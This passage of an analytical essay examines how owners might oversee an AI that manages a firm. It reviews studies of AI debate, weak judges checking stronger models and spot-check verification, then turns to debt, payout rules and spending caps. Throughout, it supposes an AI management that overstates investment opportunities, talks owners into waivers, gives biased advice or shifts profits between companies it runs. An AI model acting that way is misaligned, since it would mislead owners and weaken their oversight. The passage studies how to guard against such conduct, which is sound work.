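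*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements in experiments with 507 people. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

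Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, with three turns a side and at most 100 words a turn. In the consultancies, it argued for one statement, either the true one or the false one, and answered questions. Participants chose a statement before and after each session.

| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
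| Debate, with judges' votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements after debate were statistically significant, and the small decline after consultancy was not. But 57.6% accuracy is modest when guessing would give 50%, and the people who read debates had started with unusually low accuracy. They finished about 9 percentage points more accurate than the people who had heard one adviser, but with roughly 100 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The finding is encouraging for owners, but relying on debate alone for a large investment would be a mistake.

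Two further results could help a board decide how to use a debate. The first is that confident judges were right more often. Among participants who read a debate on the same question, 61.3% of all final judgments were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of the judgments were that confident, so a board that acted only when it was very sure would seldom act. The second is that discussion did not improve accuracy. In the discussion groups, accuracy was 63% at the end of the debate and 62% after people had discussed it, so directors might do as well to vote separately.

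AI judges gained less. When the researchers had not planted a belief in it, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 84% to 77% after a consultancy and from 85% to 79% after a debate, though the second drop was not quite significant. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, dropped from 72% to 48%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, and Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps a judge most when it provides information the judge lacks. A board would usually lack such information.

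### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), further examines when an AI judge benefits from debate, using 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debates, a critic based on the same stronger model also read the solution and said whether it agreed. No model had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong, which makes the comparison with consultancy fairer than in experiments that assign the adviser a false answer.

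They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. A judge who approves everything scores badly, however many of the solutions are right.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
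| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

The third gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, but remained significant.

Debate helped only when the critic was better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge was alone, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just reporting them. Neither condition held in the last two pairs. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% when it heard one adviser, but in only 16% to 31% when a critic was present. It seems to have relied on the critic instead of checking for itself. Directors could easily do the same with a confident report from a rival AI. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five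 pairs of models.

Where debate helped, it made judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong solution, without making them reject many more correct ones. Wrongly approving a project is the error that owners of a cash-rich firm should worry about most. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than later rebuttals, so a board could ask for one independent critique and spend the rest of its time checking the critic's points.

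These judges were only moderately weaker than the models they judged. Elasky and colleagues also describe *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels and others, 2025), which studied four games in which a weaker AI system tried to oversee a stronger one: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a wargame. The researchers rated the players' skill much as chess federations do. For a given gap in skill, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in every game it succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. A rival that keeps an AI management honest may therefore fail to do so after the management's next upgrade, unless the owners upgrade the rival too.

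### Checking a case without understanding all of it

A director who can't follow an engineer's whole argument can still check whether a supplier really quoted the price it mentions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when a series of such checks justifies accepting an AI system's claim. The claim has to be definitely true or false. Each check needs a known chance of exposing an error if there is one, whatever the AI answers. The person has to be able to do the checks reliably, with a known limit on how often they make mistakes.

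The paper's example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, then picks requirements at random and checks them against the original records. If there are *J* requirements and at least one fails, a random check finds a failure with probability at least 1/*J*. The AI can't steer the organiser away from the failure because it doesn't choose what the organiser checks.

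Let *c* be the chance that the person carries out a check correctly, and *d* the chance that a correctly executed check exposes a false claim. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − *cd*. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, the person needs enough passes, *n*, to satisfy

(1 − *cd*)^*n* ≤ 0.05.

Suppose an investment proposal rests on 100 contracts, the AI management says that all of them are genuine, and a director checks each one correctly 90% of the time. If 20 are false, 16 random checks will probably catch at least one. If only one is false, the director needs 332 random checks for about the same chance of catching it, so it would be quicker to read all 100. Random checks are therefore good at catching widespread fabrication but poor at finding a single false contract on which the whole proposal depends. Owners should always check the few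 contracts that matter most and sample the rest.

More checks also give an honest proposal more chances to fail by mistake. If the director is right 90% of the time, the method guarantees a true claim only about a 19% chance of passing 16 checks. If the director is right 99% of the time, 14 checks are enough to catch the 20 false contracts, and a true claim has at least an 87% chance of passing. Making each check easy to do well may therefore be worth more than adding checks. These figures assume that the AI management supplies every document the director asks for.

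Breaking a case into small pieces can help even when someone could, in principle, check the whole thing at once. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a person checks the claimed product of two large tables of numbers. Redoing the full multiplication is exact but tiring, so the person might make a mistake and accept a false answer up to 6.2% of the time. Five quick random tests take the same total effort and lower that limit to 3.3%. The researchers assumed how tiring each method is and have not tested the approach on people.

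They did run simulations in which one AI model questioned another without following these formal rules. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged answers from the stronger Sonnet 4.6. It accepted 67% of the correct first answers and 15% of the wrong ones without change. On much harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer a reason to believe an answer. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, did better on the same hard questions, with the judge accepting 73% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones. Questioning an expert seems to work only while the judge understands enough to ask about the right things.

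### Questions with no answer yet

In all these experiments the researchers could check whether the judge was right, but nobody can look up what a new factory will earn. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will help with tasks such as planning experiments, where nobody can quickly check the answer, but they call this an untested hypothesis.

Debate may work less well on forecasts. The original case for it, as Carro and colleagues note, assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. It is hard to claim convincingly that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, because many photographs and timetables show otherwise. But a claim that a business will grow by 2% a year for ever doesn't contradict any fact that exists today. If a rival points out that similar businesses grew more slowly, the manager can reply that this one is different, and both may be arguing honestly.

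A forecast still has parts that owners can test. A growth estimate may depend on a claim about last year's prices, or on a competitor's public plans. A critic can separate these claims and show which one matters most, even if it can't predict the outcome. Owners could also test the critic on old proposals whose results they know, to see whether it spots the bad ones more often than the board does alone. These proposals would have to come from private records, because a model's training data may include well-known successes and failures.

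### When the rival sees only what the manager shows it

Suppose the AI management supports a proposal with steadily growing sales from one trial shop. A rival that receives only the proposal can confirm the arithmetic and object that one shop isn't much evidence, but it can't discover that two other trial shops closed. If the owners can't find this out either, the debate may leave them overconfident, because a second expert has checked the figures and found no mistake.

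Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that checking a figure against its source document does not show that the document is correct. If the AI management also keeps the firm's databases, a rival that reads them still relies partly on the manager. Owners would need some evidence from elsewhere, such as bank statements, or replies from customers and suppliers whom the rival contacts directly.

According to Carro and colleagues, debate beat consultancy in a 2023 study by Julian Michael and others in which the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When one debater misrepresented the text, the other could quote the passage that proved it. A board with no time to read the firm's records would be in much the same position if both the AI management and the rival could read them. It would lose most of this benefit if only the management had access. Giving a rival full access is therefore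 probably more valuable than choosing a slightly cleverer rival, though a second system could then leak the firm's secrets.

### When the rival makes the same mistakes

A rival with its own data may still agree with the manager for the wrong reasons. If both are copies of one model, they learned from the same text and rewards, so they are likely to have similar blind spots. For example, a second copy of Claude Fable 5.1 might well mistake the same lucky result for a real improvement.

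Suppose that one AI assessor approves a bad project 20% of the time. If three assessors make their mistakes independently and the majority decides, they approve a bad project about 10% of the time. With seven, this falls to about 3%. Now suppose that the assessors all give the same answer in half of all cases because of their shared training, and judge independently in the rest. Three of them then approve a bad project about 15% of the time, and seven about 12%. Adding more assessors cannot bring the rate below 10%, because their shared answer is still wrong 20% of the time.

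Carro and colleagues found a similar result with panels of AI judges. They planted a true or a false belief in each judge, so that either belief could hold a narrow majority. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a panel of seven was no more accurate than a panel of three. Discussion could make matters worse. In the three-judge panels, 26% of the outnumbered judges with the right answer gave it up, while only 18% of the outnumbered judges with the wrong answer corrected it.

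Panels did better when the researchers mixed several companies' models and gave them different personalities. Those two figures became 19% and 26%, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. The experiment can't show whether the models or the personalities caused the improvement. The researchers also planted the shared errors, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often leading models make the same mistake on their own. Different companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the models in a mixed panel might still share mistakes, such as misjudging a whole industry.

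A rival that shares the AI management's goal could be as harmful as one that shares its blind spots. If the owners give both the same growth target, the rival has no reason to object to a project that adds revenue at a loss. If they rewarded the rival for every objection, it would object too often, and directors would soon learn to ignore it. It might be better to reward only the objections that directors check and find to be true. The owners should choose the rival themselves, because a manager could pick one that tends to agree.

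### What owners can check in the three projects

In the earlier example, the disagreement was about Projects B and C, which were worth funding only under the hopeful estimates. The table lists the separate claims made for them, with amounts in millions.

| Claim | Can owners check it now? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| B costs 30 | Yes | Suppliers' quotes |
| B yields 2.7 in its first year | Mostly | Signed leases or orders |
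| At 2% growth, B is worth 33.75 | Yes | Arithmetic |
| B's yield grows by 2% a year for ever | No | Only the past record of similar businesses |
| C costs 30 | Yes | Quotes and contracts |
| C is worth 480 if it succeeds | Partly | A buyer's written commitment, if there is one |
| C has a 7% chance of success | No | Perhaps a few earlier ventures of the same kind |

Owners can sometimes reject a project using only the claims they can check. If the signed leases support only 2.3 a year, B is worth 28.75 even with 2% growth, and the owners can refuse it without settling the growth rate. If the only buyer for C has agreed to pay an amount worth 400, C is worth 28 at a 7% chance of success, so they can refuse it too. An AI management that expects these checks has good reason to get the leases and contracts right. Premise 4, that owners cannot refute the manager's estimates, is therefore too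 strong as a general claim.

But if all the leases and contracts are in order, B depends on whether growth will exceed 1%, and C depends on whether the chance of success exceeds 6.25%. Even a fairly good judge is of limited use on these two questions.

Suppose the owners think the two estimates for each project are equally likely to be right. With no further information, they should fund B, which has an expected gain of 0.375 million, and refuse C, which has an expected loss of 1.2 million. A judge who always knew which estimate was right would improve the expected result by 1.5 million on B and 1.8 million on C.

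A judge who was right 57.6% of the time in either case, as the people who read debates were, would be worth about 0.07 million to the owners on B, which might not cover the cost of the debate. The same judge would be worth nothing on C. The owners need to be 62.5% sure of the hopeful estimate before they fund C, and a favourable verdict would make them only 57.6% sure, so they would refuse it whatever the judge said. A judge who was right 65.3% of the time, as the confidence-weighted votes were, would be worth about 0.33 million on B and 0.13 million on C.

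These sums rest on a generous assumption about debate, that people would judge growth rates and odds as well as they judged statements about supersonic aircraft. The owners might do better on B, where a rival can search the records of hundreds of similar businesses for any that kept growing. For C there may be few earlier ventures, and if three out of fifty succeeded, both the manager and the rival could reasonably say the record supports them.

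## Payout rules that do not ask whether projects are good

Owners can get their cash without knowing whether Project B will grow or how likely Project C is to succeed. If a firm owes investors 60 million on 1 June, the manager's forecasts don't change that, however persuasive they are. So even if all four premises of the argument are true, it doesn't follow that payout discipline loses its force.

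Hart and Moore (1994) explain in *Debt and Seniority* why courts can enforce a promise to pay investors a set amount more easily than a rule about projects. A court can establish how much money investors received. If a company's charter told the manager to invest only in projects that return more than they cost, a judge could not tell whether he had obeyed. A rule to pay out all of this year's earnings has a similar problem, because a court may be unable to establish what the earnings were.

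But the firm must also make the payment when its projects are good, and the owners then lose gains they would have kept with a better-informed decision.

### A manager who always says cash is short

In *Managerial Discretion and Optimal Financing Policies* (1990), René Stulz modelled a company whose many small shareholders can see neither its cash flow nor its investments. The manager enjoys investing and spends whatever he has on it, so he always tells the shareholders that the firm has too little cash to fund its good projects. Even when this is true, they can't believe him, because he would say the same if the firm had plenty. They can only decide beforehand how much money he will have, by making the firm owe regular payments or by giving it extra capital.

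Suppose a firm's good projects cost $100 in total and its cash flow is equally likely to be $80, $120 or $160. Each dollar of good projects left unfunded costs the owners 20 cents, and each dollar spent beyond the good projects wastes 30 cents.

| Owners' policy | Invested when cash flow is 80 / 120 / 160 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Give the manager another 20 | 100 / 140 / 180 | 12.0 |
| Do nothing | 80 / 120 / 160 | 9.3 |
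| Require a payment of 20 | 60 / 100 / 140 | 6.7 |
| Require a payment of 60 | 20 / 60 / 100 | 8.0 |

A required payment of 20 is best, although it leaves the good projects 40 short in the worst year and lets the manager waste money in the best year. Owners who believed him would give him the 20 he says he lacks, and would do worst of all. If they required a payment of more than 80, the firm would sometimes default, and its creditors might break up a business that was worth more as a whole.

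In Stulz's model, the manager misreports the firm's cash. Owners can usually check a bank balance, so an AI management would be more likely to overstate its investment opportunities. The same reasoning still applies, and the owners have to base its funding on what they know about firms of that kind.

### Debt that limits further borrowing

Taking cash out of a firm achieves little if the manager can borrow it back. Hart and Moore therefore studied long-term debt in a firm that has to raise money for its next project. Its manager wants to build an empire, and no affordable bonus would persuade him to turn a project down. The firm already has senior debt, whose holders must be paid in full before any later lender receives anything.

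New lenders will provide the money only if enough will be left to repay them. With interest rates at zero for simplicity, the manager can invest whenever

value of existing assets + project's return − project's cost ≥ existing debt.

Suppose a firm owes 50, its existing assets are worth 50, and a new project costs 20. The manager can raise the money only if the project returns at least 20. The debt therefore allows every worthwhile project and no others, without the owners having to evaluate any of them.

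This works so well because the assets are worth exactly as much as the debt. If they turn out to be worth 60, a project that costs 20 and returns only 10 still gets funded, because the firm ends up with 70, enough to pay the old creditors 50 and the new lenders 20. The shareholders get nothing, but would have had 10 without the project. If the assets are worth only 40, a project that costs 20 and returns 25 can't get funding, because the firm would have 65 and only 15 would be left for the new lenders after the old creditors were paid. The investors as a group miss a gain of 5.

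The order of payment matters because a manager who could promise to repay new lenders first could borrow 20 against assets of 50 for a project that returned nothing. Hart and Moore cite a study by Clifford Smith and Jerold Warner in which more than 90% of 87 public debt issues from 1974 and 1975 restricted further borrowing. These restrictions weakened during the 1980s but remained common.

Hart and Moore also see such debt as a sign that investors distrust managers. Firms issue a lot of debt that prevents managers from postponing payments or taking on new debt that ranks ahead of it. If managers were loyal, firms could allow both and avoid the costs of bankruptcy.

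But their rule still needs someone to judge the project. They assume that investors can see what the project will return, and admit that this fits the most sophisticated investors better than average ones. Suppose the firm has assets worth 50 and its AI management convinces a lender that a project returning 10 will return 24. The lender puts in 20 and gets 10 back.

The lender bears that loss, so it has a good reason to check the project. It has less reason if the existing assets are worth 60, because it will get its 20 back even if it funds the project that returns 10. Lenders therefore judge projects carefully only to the extent that the firm's other assets don't protect them. Owners who want lenders to examine new projects carefully have to keep those assets committed to someone else.

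### Letting the manager choose below a cap

Hart and Moore describe one case in which the best arrangement resembles an overdraft. If all projects return the same amount but some cost more, the cheap ones are the good ones, so the owners should let the manager raise up to a fixed sum.

A spending cap works in a similar way. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) builds on work that Bengt Holmström began in 1977. Holmström pointed out that letting someone decide within limits is equivalent to asking them for information and promising to act on it in a particular way. In the cheap-talk model, the owners made no such promise and, after listening to the manager, did whatever they thought best.

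With that model's range of 0 to 1, or 0 to 100 million, the best cap is 1 − *b*, where *b* is the manager's bias. With a bias of 0.1, the owners let him invest up to 90 million. He invests 10 million too much if the best amount is below 80 million, and 90 million if it is above that. Best amounts between 80 and 100 million average 90 million, so the owners couldn't pick a better figure for those cases without knowing more.

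The expected squared error is

*b*² − 4*b*³/3,

which is 0.0087 when *b* is 0.1. Cheap talk gives 0.031. A fixed budget of 50 million, which ignores the manager altogether, gives 0.083. The table shows the square roots of these errors, in millions, for several levels of bias.

| Bias (*b*) | Best cap | Typical error with the cap | After cheap talk | If the manager decides freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
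| 0.05 | 95 | 4.8 | 12.6 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 90 | 9.3 | 17.6 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 80 | 17.1 | 24.7 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 20.4 | 28.9 | 25 |
| 0.30 | 70 | 23.2 | 28.9 | 30 |

A fixed budget has a typical error of 28.9 million in every row. The cap has a smaller error until the bias reaches 0.5, when the best cap is 50 million and the manager always spends all of it. For a slightly biased manager, the cap is barely better than complete freedom, and a fixed budget is far worse than either.

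If the firm has 100 million, a cap of 90 million on investment guarantees the owners a payout of only 10 million. They receive more on average, because in most years the manager doesn't want to spend the full amount. With a bias of 0.1, he invests 58 million on average and leaves 42 million to pay out.

This depends heavily on the kind of bias the manager has. The manager in the model wants to spend 10 million more than is best, and then stops. Jensen's managers, as Hart and Moore read him, always have another use for the firm's cash. A manager like that spends up to any cap the owners set, so every cap becomes a fixed budget and the owners should set it at 50 million. An AI management with a target for total revenue might do the same. Before relying on a generous cap, owners therefore need to find out whether the system ever leaves money unspent.

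The cap is also less useful when good opportunities are rare. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that if the manager's bias is small, letting him choose any amount up to a cap is the best rule for almost all common distributions. But suppose the best investment is usually small, averaging about 10 million, and larger amounts are steadily less likely (an exponential distribution). If the manager wants over 10 million more than is best, the owners should ignore him, invest about 10 million and take the other 90 million. Jensen's oil companies, the case that worried him most, were close to this situation, so a strict payout rule makes most sense for them.

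### Keeping to the cap

Owners who set a cap also have to let the manager choose any amount below it. If he asks for 30 million and they know his bias is 10 million, they can work out that the best amount is 20 million and will be tempted to give him only that. Once they do, later managers will expect the same treatment and exaggerate how much they need.

Alonso and Matouschek model owners who meet a new manager in every period and have no binding contract. The owners keep their promise only because breaking it would permanently return them to cheap talk. With a bias of 0.1, cutting one request reduces the squared error by 0.01 once, while the return to cheap talk adds about 0.022 in every later period. The owners will therefore keep the promise if they give the next decision at least 31% as much weight as the present one. With a bias of 0.2, they need to give it 56%, so the promise is harder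 to keep when the manager is more biased. Owners who plan to sell the firm next month might break it.

The top of the range is easier. A manager who asks for more than the cap of 90 million reveals only that the best amount is between 80 and 100 million. Since those amounts average 90 million, the owners have no reason to raise the cap unless he can prove something more specific. An AI management could write a thousand pages arguing for more, but that would not change this if it would have written them whatever the best amount was. For the rare project that needs 100 million, the owners could combine the cap with an audit, as headquarters does with spending accounts in Malenko's model.

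### What a strict rule costs

A fixed budget misses the best investment by more, on average, as the manager's informational advantage grows. Suppose the manager knows the best investment exactly, while the owners know only that it lies within a range of width *L*. A fixed budget in the middle of this range has an expected squared error of *L*²/12. If the manager can invest freely up to the best cap, the expected squared error is *b*² − 4*b*³/(3*L*), which is always below *b*². Both *b* and *L* are in millions.

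With a bias of 10 million, the typical errors are as follows.

| Range the owners can't narrow down (millions) | Typical error, fixed budget | Typical error, best cap | How often the cap binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.9 | 9.3 | 20% |
| 200 | 57.7 | 9.7 | 10% |
| 400 | 115.5 | 9.8 | 5% |

When the range doubles, the typical error of a fixed budget doubles too, while the cost of giving the manager discretion hardly changes. Careful owners would therefore relax the rule, and the best cap would bind less and less often. An AI management could weaken payout discipline this way without deceiving anybody, because ignoring what the system knew would cost the owners too much. If its bias really were only 10 million, the owners would be right to give it more freedom.

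The owners could lose a lot if they were wrong about the bias. Suppose the range is 200 million and they set a cap of 190 million because they think the bias is 10 million. If it is really 80 million, the typical error rises to about 66 million, compared with 57.7 million under a fixed budget. Owners are most tempted to relax the rule for the systems that know the most, and these may also be new systems whose bias nobody has had time to measure.

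In the three-project example, a rule that forces the firm to pay out 60 million leaves it with enough for Project A only. The owners then avoid a loss of 9 million on B and C if the hopeful estimates are wrong, but miss a gain of 7.35 million if they are right. Suppose the firm faces the same choice every year for ten years. If the estimates are right in three of those years, the rule saves 63 million and forgoes about 22 million. If they are right in seven, it saves 27 million and forgoes about 51 million. The owners need the same 55% confidence in the estimates to waive the payout as they needed to approve B and C.

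A compulsory payout of 30 million might do better than a payout of the full 60 million or none at all. Suppose that for each of Projects B and C the cautious and hopeful estimates are equally likely to be right, independently of the other project, and that only the manager knows which estimate is right. That payout leaves enough for Project A and one of the others. Since B and C cost the same, a manager who merely likes to invest has no reason to choose the worse one. If he chooses the better one, the owners gain about 2 million from it on average. They would gain nothing from B and C if they took the full 60 million, and would lose about 0.8 million if they took no payout and he funded both.

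The owners get this benefit without asking the manager for an estimate, because they make money scarce and let him decide what to give up. This works less well if ranking the projects by his objective gives a different order from ranking them by theirs. An AI manager scored on next year's revenue would choose Project B every time, because C will probably return nothing. The owners' average gain would then fall to about 0.4 million.

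### Choosing the amount

Choosing the size of the compulsory payment still requires a judgement about the firm's projects, but owners can judge them in general, before the manager proposes a particular one.

Hart and Moore show that the best amount of long-term debt makes the projects that only just get funded break even on average. If the value of the existing assets and the return on the project are independent and normally distributed, the best debt is

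average asset value + (variance of asset value / variance of project return) × (project's cost − average project return).

Suppose the assets are worth 50 on average, the project costs 20, and the value of the assets and the project's return have equal variance. The best debt is then 48 if such projects return 22 on average and 52 if they return 18. If the variance of the assets is instead four times that of the project's return, those debt levels become 42 and 58. A firm's ability to borrow is weaker evidence about a new project when the value of the old business varies widely, so the debt has to depend more on what the owners already believe, and a mistake in that belief has a larger effect.

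The amount also needs regular revision. In the model, if the existing assets become worth 10 more in every case, the best debt also rises by 10. Without revision, an AI management that ran the existing business very well could borrow against the extra value to fund bad projects, as the firm with assets of 60 and debt of 50 did.

Owners may not know the firm's prospects well enough to make these adjustments. *Managerial discretion and optimal financing policies with cash flow uncertainty* extends Stulz's model to shareholders who are unsure even of the firm's average cash flow. Debt then controls the manager poorly, and the best amount of borrowing falls as expected earnings become more uncertain. Consistent with this prediction, non-financial British companies borrowed less when analysts' monthly forecasts of their earnings per share were more volatile. Fear of default could produce the same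 pattern, since a firm with unpredictable earnings has reason to borrow less even if its manager is perfectly loyal. But among poorly managed firms, those with more debt also performed better, which fits the idea that debt disciplines managers better than it fits fear of default.

In Hart and Moore's model, a manager left to himself would choose no debt. They suppose instead that a founder sets the debt before selling the company to the public, or that the manager accepts it because he fears a hostile takeover. Owners who put an AI in charge could, like the founder, fix the payment before the system starts work. If they asked the AI how much debt to set, its advice would be subject to the same bias as its investment proposals.

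### Waiving the payment

A rule that forbids bad investments will sometimes forbid a good one, and everyone may then want an exception. In the earlier example, a firm with assets of 40 and debt of 50 can't fund a project that costs 20 and returns 25. If the old creditors reduced their claim to 44, they would receive 44 instead of 40, and the new lenders would be left with 21, enough to cover the 20 they lent.

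Thousands of small creditors may never agree to take a cut. Each gets 88 cents on the dollar if everyone accepts, but a creditor who refuses gets the full dollar as long as nearly all the others accept, so each prefers to leave the cut to the rest. Hart and Moore cite research by Stuart Gilson and colleagues on badly distressed American companies between 1978 and 1987, in which more than half of the attempts to renegotiate debt privately failed, and failure was more likely when there were more creditors. Hart and Moore add that the Trust Indenture Act of 1939 forbids publicly issued American bonds from letting a majority of holders reduce what the firm owes to the rest.

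The difficulty of renegotiating with many bondholders can help owners who fear a persuasive manager. An AI management could make renegotiation easier by writing to each bondholder and answering their questions, but even a bondholder who fully believed its case would prefer that the others take the cut in what they are owed. A single bank can grant a waiver as soon as it is convinced, so how well its loan protects the owners depends on how well the bank can judge projects.

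Hart and Moore point out that if renegotiation cost nothing, the best debt would be enormous. The firm would then need its creditors' permission for every investment, and they would approve the good ones. But they would need to know which ones were good. Hart and Moore compare a vote among ordinary investors to running the firm by a poorly informed committee. They add in a footnote that creditors who know little would probably forgive about the same amount whatever the project, so the firm could get the same result by owing less from the start.

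The value of a waiver therefore depends on how accurate the owners' information is. Suppose the owners of the firm with three projects have a rule that pays them 60 million, and think the hopeful and cautious estimates for B and C together are equally likely to be right. With no further information, they should never waive the rule. If they consult a judge who is right 57.6% of the time, as the people who read AI debates were, and waive the rule only after a favourable verdict, they gain about 0.2 million on average compared with always keeping it. With a judge who is right 65.3% of the time, as the confidence-weighted votes were, they gain about 0.8 million. But if the manager can talk them into a waiver every year, the rule never applies and they lose about 0.8 million a year on average.

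Owners could try to get the benefit without this risk by tying exceptions to facts that an outsider can check. For example, a contract might reduce the compulsory payout if a customer has already signed a large order. This would not help when the reason to invest is a forecast of growth or a 7% chance of success, because an outsider cannot check those estimates.

### Borrowing the money back

A manager who can't avoid the payment may be able to make it and then replace the cash. Suppose the firm with three projects pays out its 60 million and spends the remaining 40 million on Project A, which is worth 52 million. The manager then asks a bank to lend 60 million for B and C. Even on the cautious estimates, A and B are worth 79 million together, so the bank will get its money back even if C fails completely. It can lend without judging whether B and C are worth their cost.

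The owners have received their 60 million, but if the cautious estimates are right, their shares are now worth 43 million instead of 52 million. That leaves them 9 million worse off than if the firm had stopped after Project A, the same loss they would have had without the payout.

Owners can prevent this by committing the value of Project A to someone else. Suppose the firm issues senior debt worth 52 million, backed by Project A, and pays the proceeds to the owners. Any lender who funds B and C must then rely on the returns from those two projects, which are worth 51 million on the cautious estimates and 67.35 million on the hopeful ones. To put in 60 million, the lender needs to be at least 55% confident in the hopeful estimates, just as the owners did. If an AI management persuades the lender to accept those estimates and they are wrong, the lender bears the loss and the owners keep the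 proceeds of the senior debt.

Another way to separate the projects is to place B and C in a new company whose lenders have no claim on A. Hart and Moore doubt that this works if the same managers run both companies, because the managers could shift profits between them through the prices the companies charge each other. An AI that managed both companies would set those prices and keep both sets of accounts.

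## Judging investments by share prices and by results

A compulsory payment takes some cash out of the firm, but owners still want to know whether the manager invests the rest well. They can watch the share price, which combines the opinions of many investors, or wait to see what the projects earn. Neither requires them to understand data centres or oil fields.

### The oil companies

Jensen accused oil companies of wasting their cash, based partly on what investors had thought of their spending at the time. The price of crude oil rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and the companies expanded because they expected it to keep rising. Then oil consumption fell, while real interest rates and exploration costs rose. The industry needed to shrink, although its profits were high. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flow of $48.5 billion, 28% of the total for the top 200 firms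 in a business magazine's survey.

Jensen cited a study by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella of oil companies that announced changes in their exploration and development budgets between 1975 and 1981. Share prices tended to fall when a company announced more spending and to rise when it announced less. The pattern was the opposite at industrial firms, so investors were not against investment in general.

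Later estimates supported the investors' view that the industry was spending too much. B. Picchi studied 30 large oil companies and found that their exploration and development in 1982 to 1984 returned less than 10% before tax, on average. Estimates of the value the industry found for each dollar it spent ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. At 75 cents, a company that spent $1 billion would have lost $250 million of its owners' money. These estimates mostly cover later years than the share price study, so they can't confirm each of the earlier price falls.

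Oil has a public price, so investors could compare it with the cost of finding more oil and did not have to rely on the companies' own forecasts. They may lack this advantage elsewhere.

Exploration continued despite the price falls until, according to Jensen, takeovers and the threat of them stopped it. Suppose a company's existing fields are worth 100 and its managers are about to spend 20 on exploration that will find oil worth 15. Its shares are then worth 95 in total. Someone who buys the company for 95 and cancels the exploration gains 5, so the low share price gives outsiders a reason to buy the company and change its policy.

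Shareholders gained more than $17 billion from the mergers of Gulf with Chevron, Getty with Texaco, and Conoco with DuPont. Phillips and Unocal cut spending and bought back shares under threat of takeover, and Arco did so voluntarily. Shareholders in these three companies gained between 20% and 35% of market value. Diamond Shamrock's market value fell 2% on the day it announced that it would cut its cash dividend by 43% and raise exploration spending by $100 million a year.

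### The dispute over data centres

In 2026 investors began a similar argument with the companies that build most of the data centres for AI. In *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*, Murugaboopathy and Dogra (2026) added up analysts' forecasts for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. The forecasts implied that between 2025 and 2027 annual operating cash flow would rise by about $340 billion and annual capital spending by about $534 billion, or $1.57 of extra spending for each extra dollar of cash flow.

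Alphabet's reported free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, at minus $5.9 billion, and fell to minus $9.1 billion in the third. A year earlier it had been $24.5 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). The company's shares fell 12.64% on 29 October, the day after it published the results (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow*, 2026). Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, put the loss in market value at $500 billion and said it was the worst trading day in Alphabet's history.

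Meta's reported free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier, while its capital spending rose from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion. The shares rose more than 5% in late trading on 21 October, just after the results came out (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*), but closed 7% down the next day (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

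Microsoft still had cash to spare, with operating cash flow of $58 billion and free cash flow of $18.6 billion, according to *Why Microsoft Was Rewarded for Spending Less on AI* (Thoelcke, 2026). The table compares the four largest spenders after their results for July to September 2026, in billions of dollars.

| Company | Capital spending | Reported free cash flow | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
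| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | −12.6% on 29 October |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | −7% on 22 October |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 | About +4% in late trading on 28 October |
| Amazon | About 220 planned for 2026 | −42.4 over twelve months | About −7% in late trading on 29 October |

The managers justify the spending mainly by pointing to demand. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, more than doubled its revenue in a year, and its quarterly operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted future revenue, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. Meta, which has no comparable cloud business, argues that AI already improves its advertising but admits that some newer uses will take longer to produce a return.

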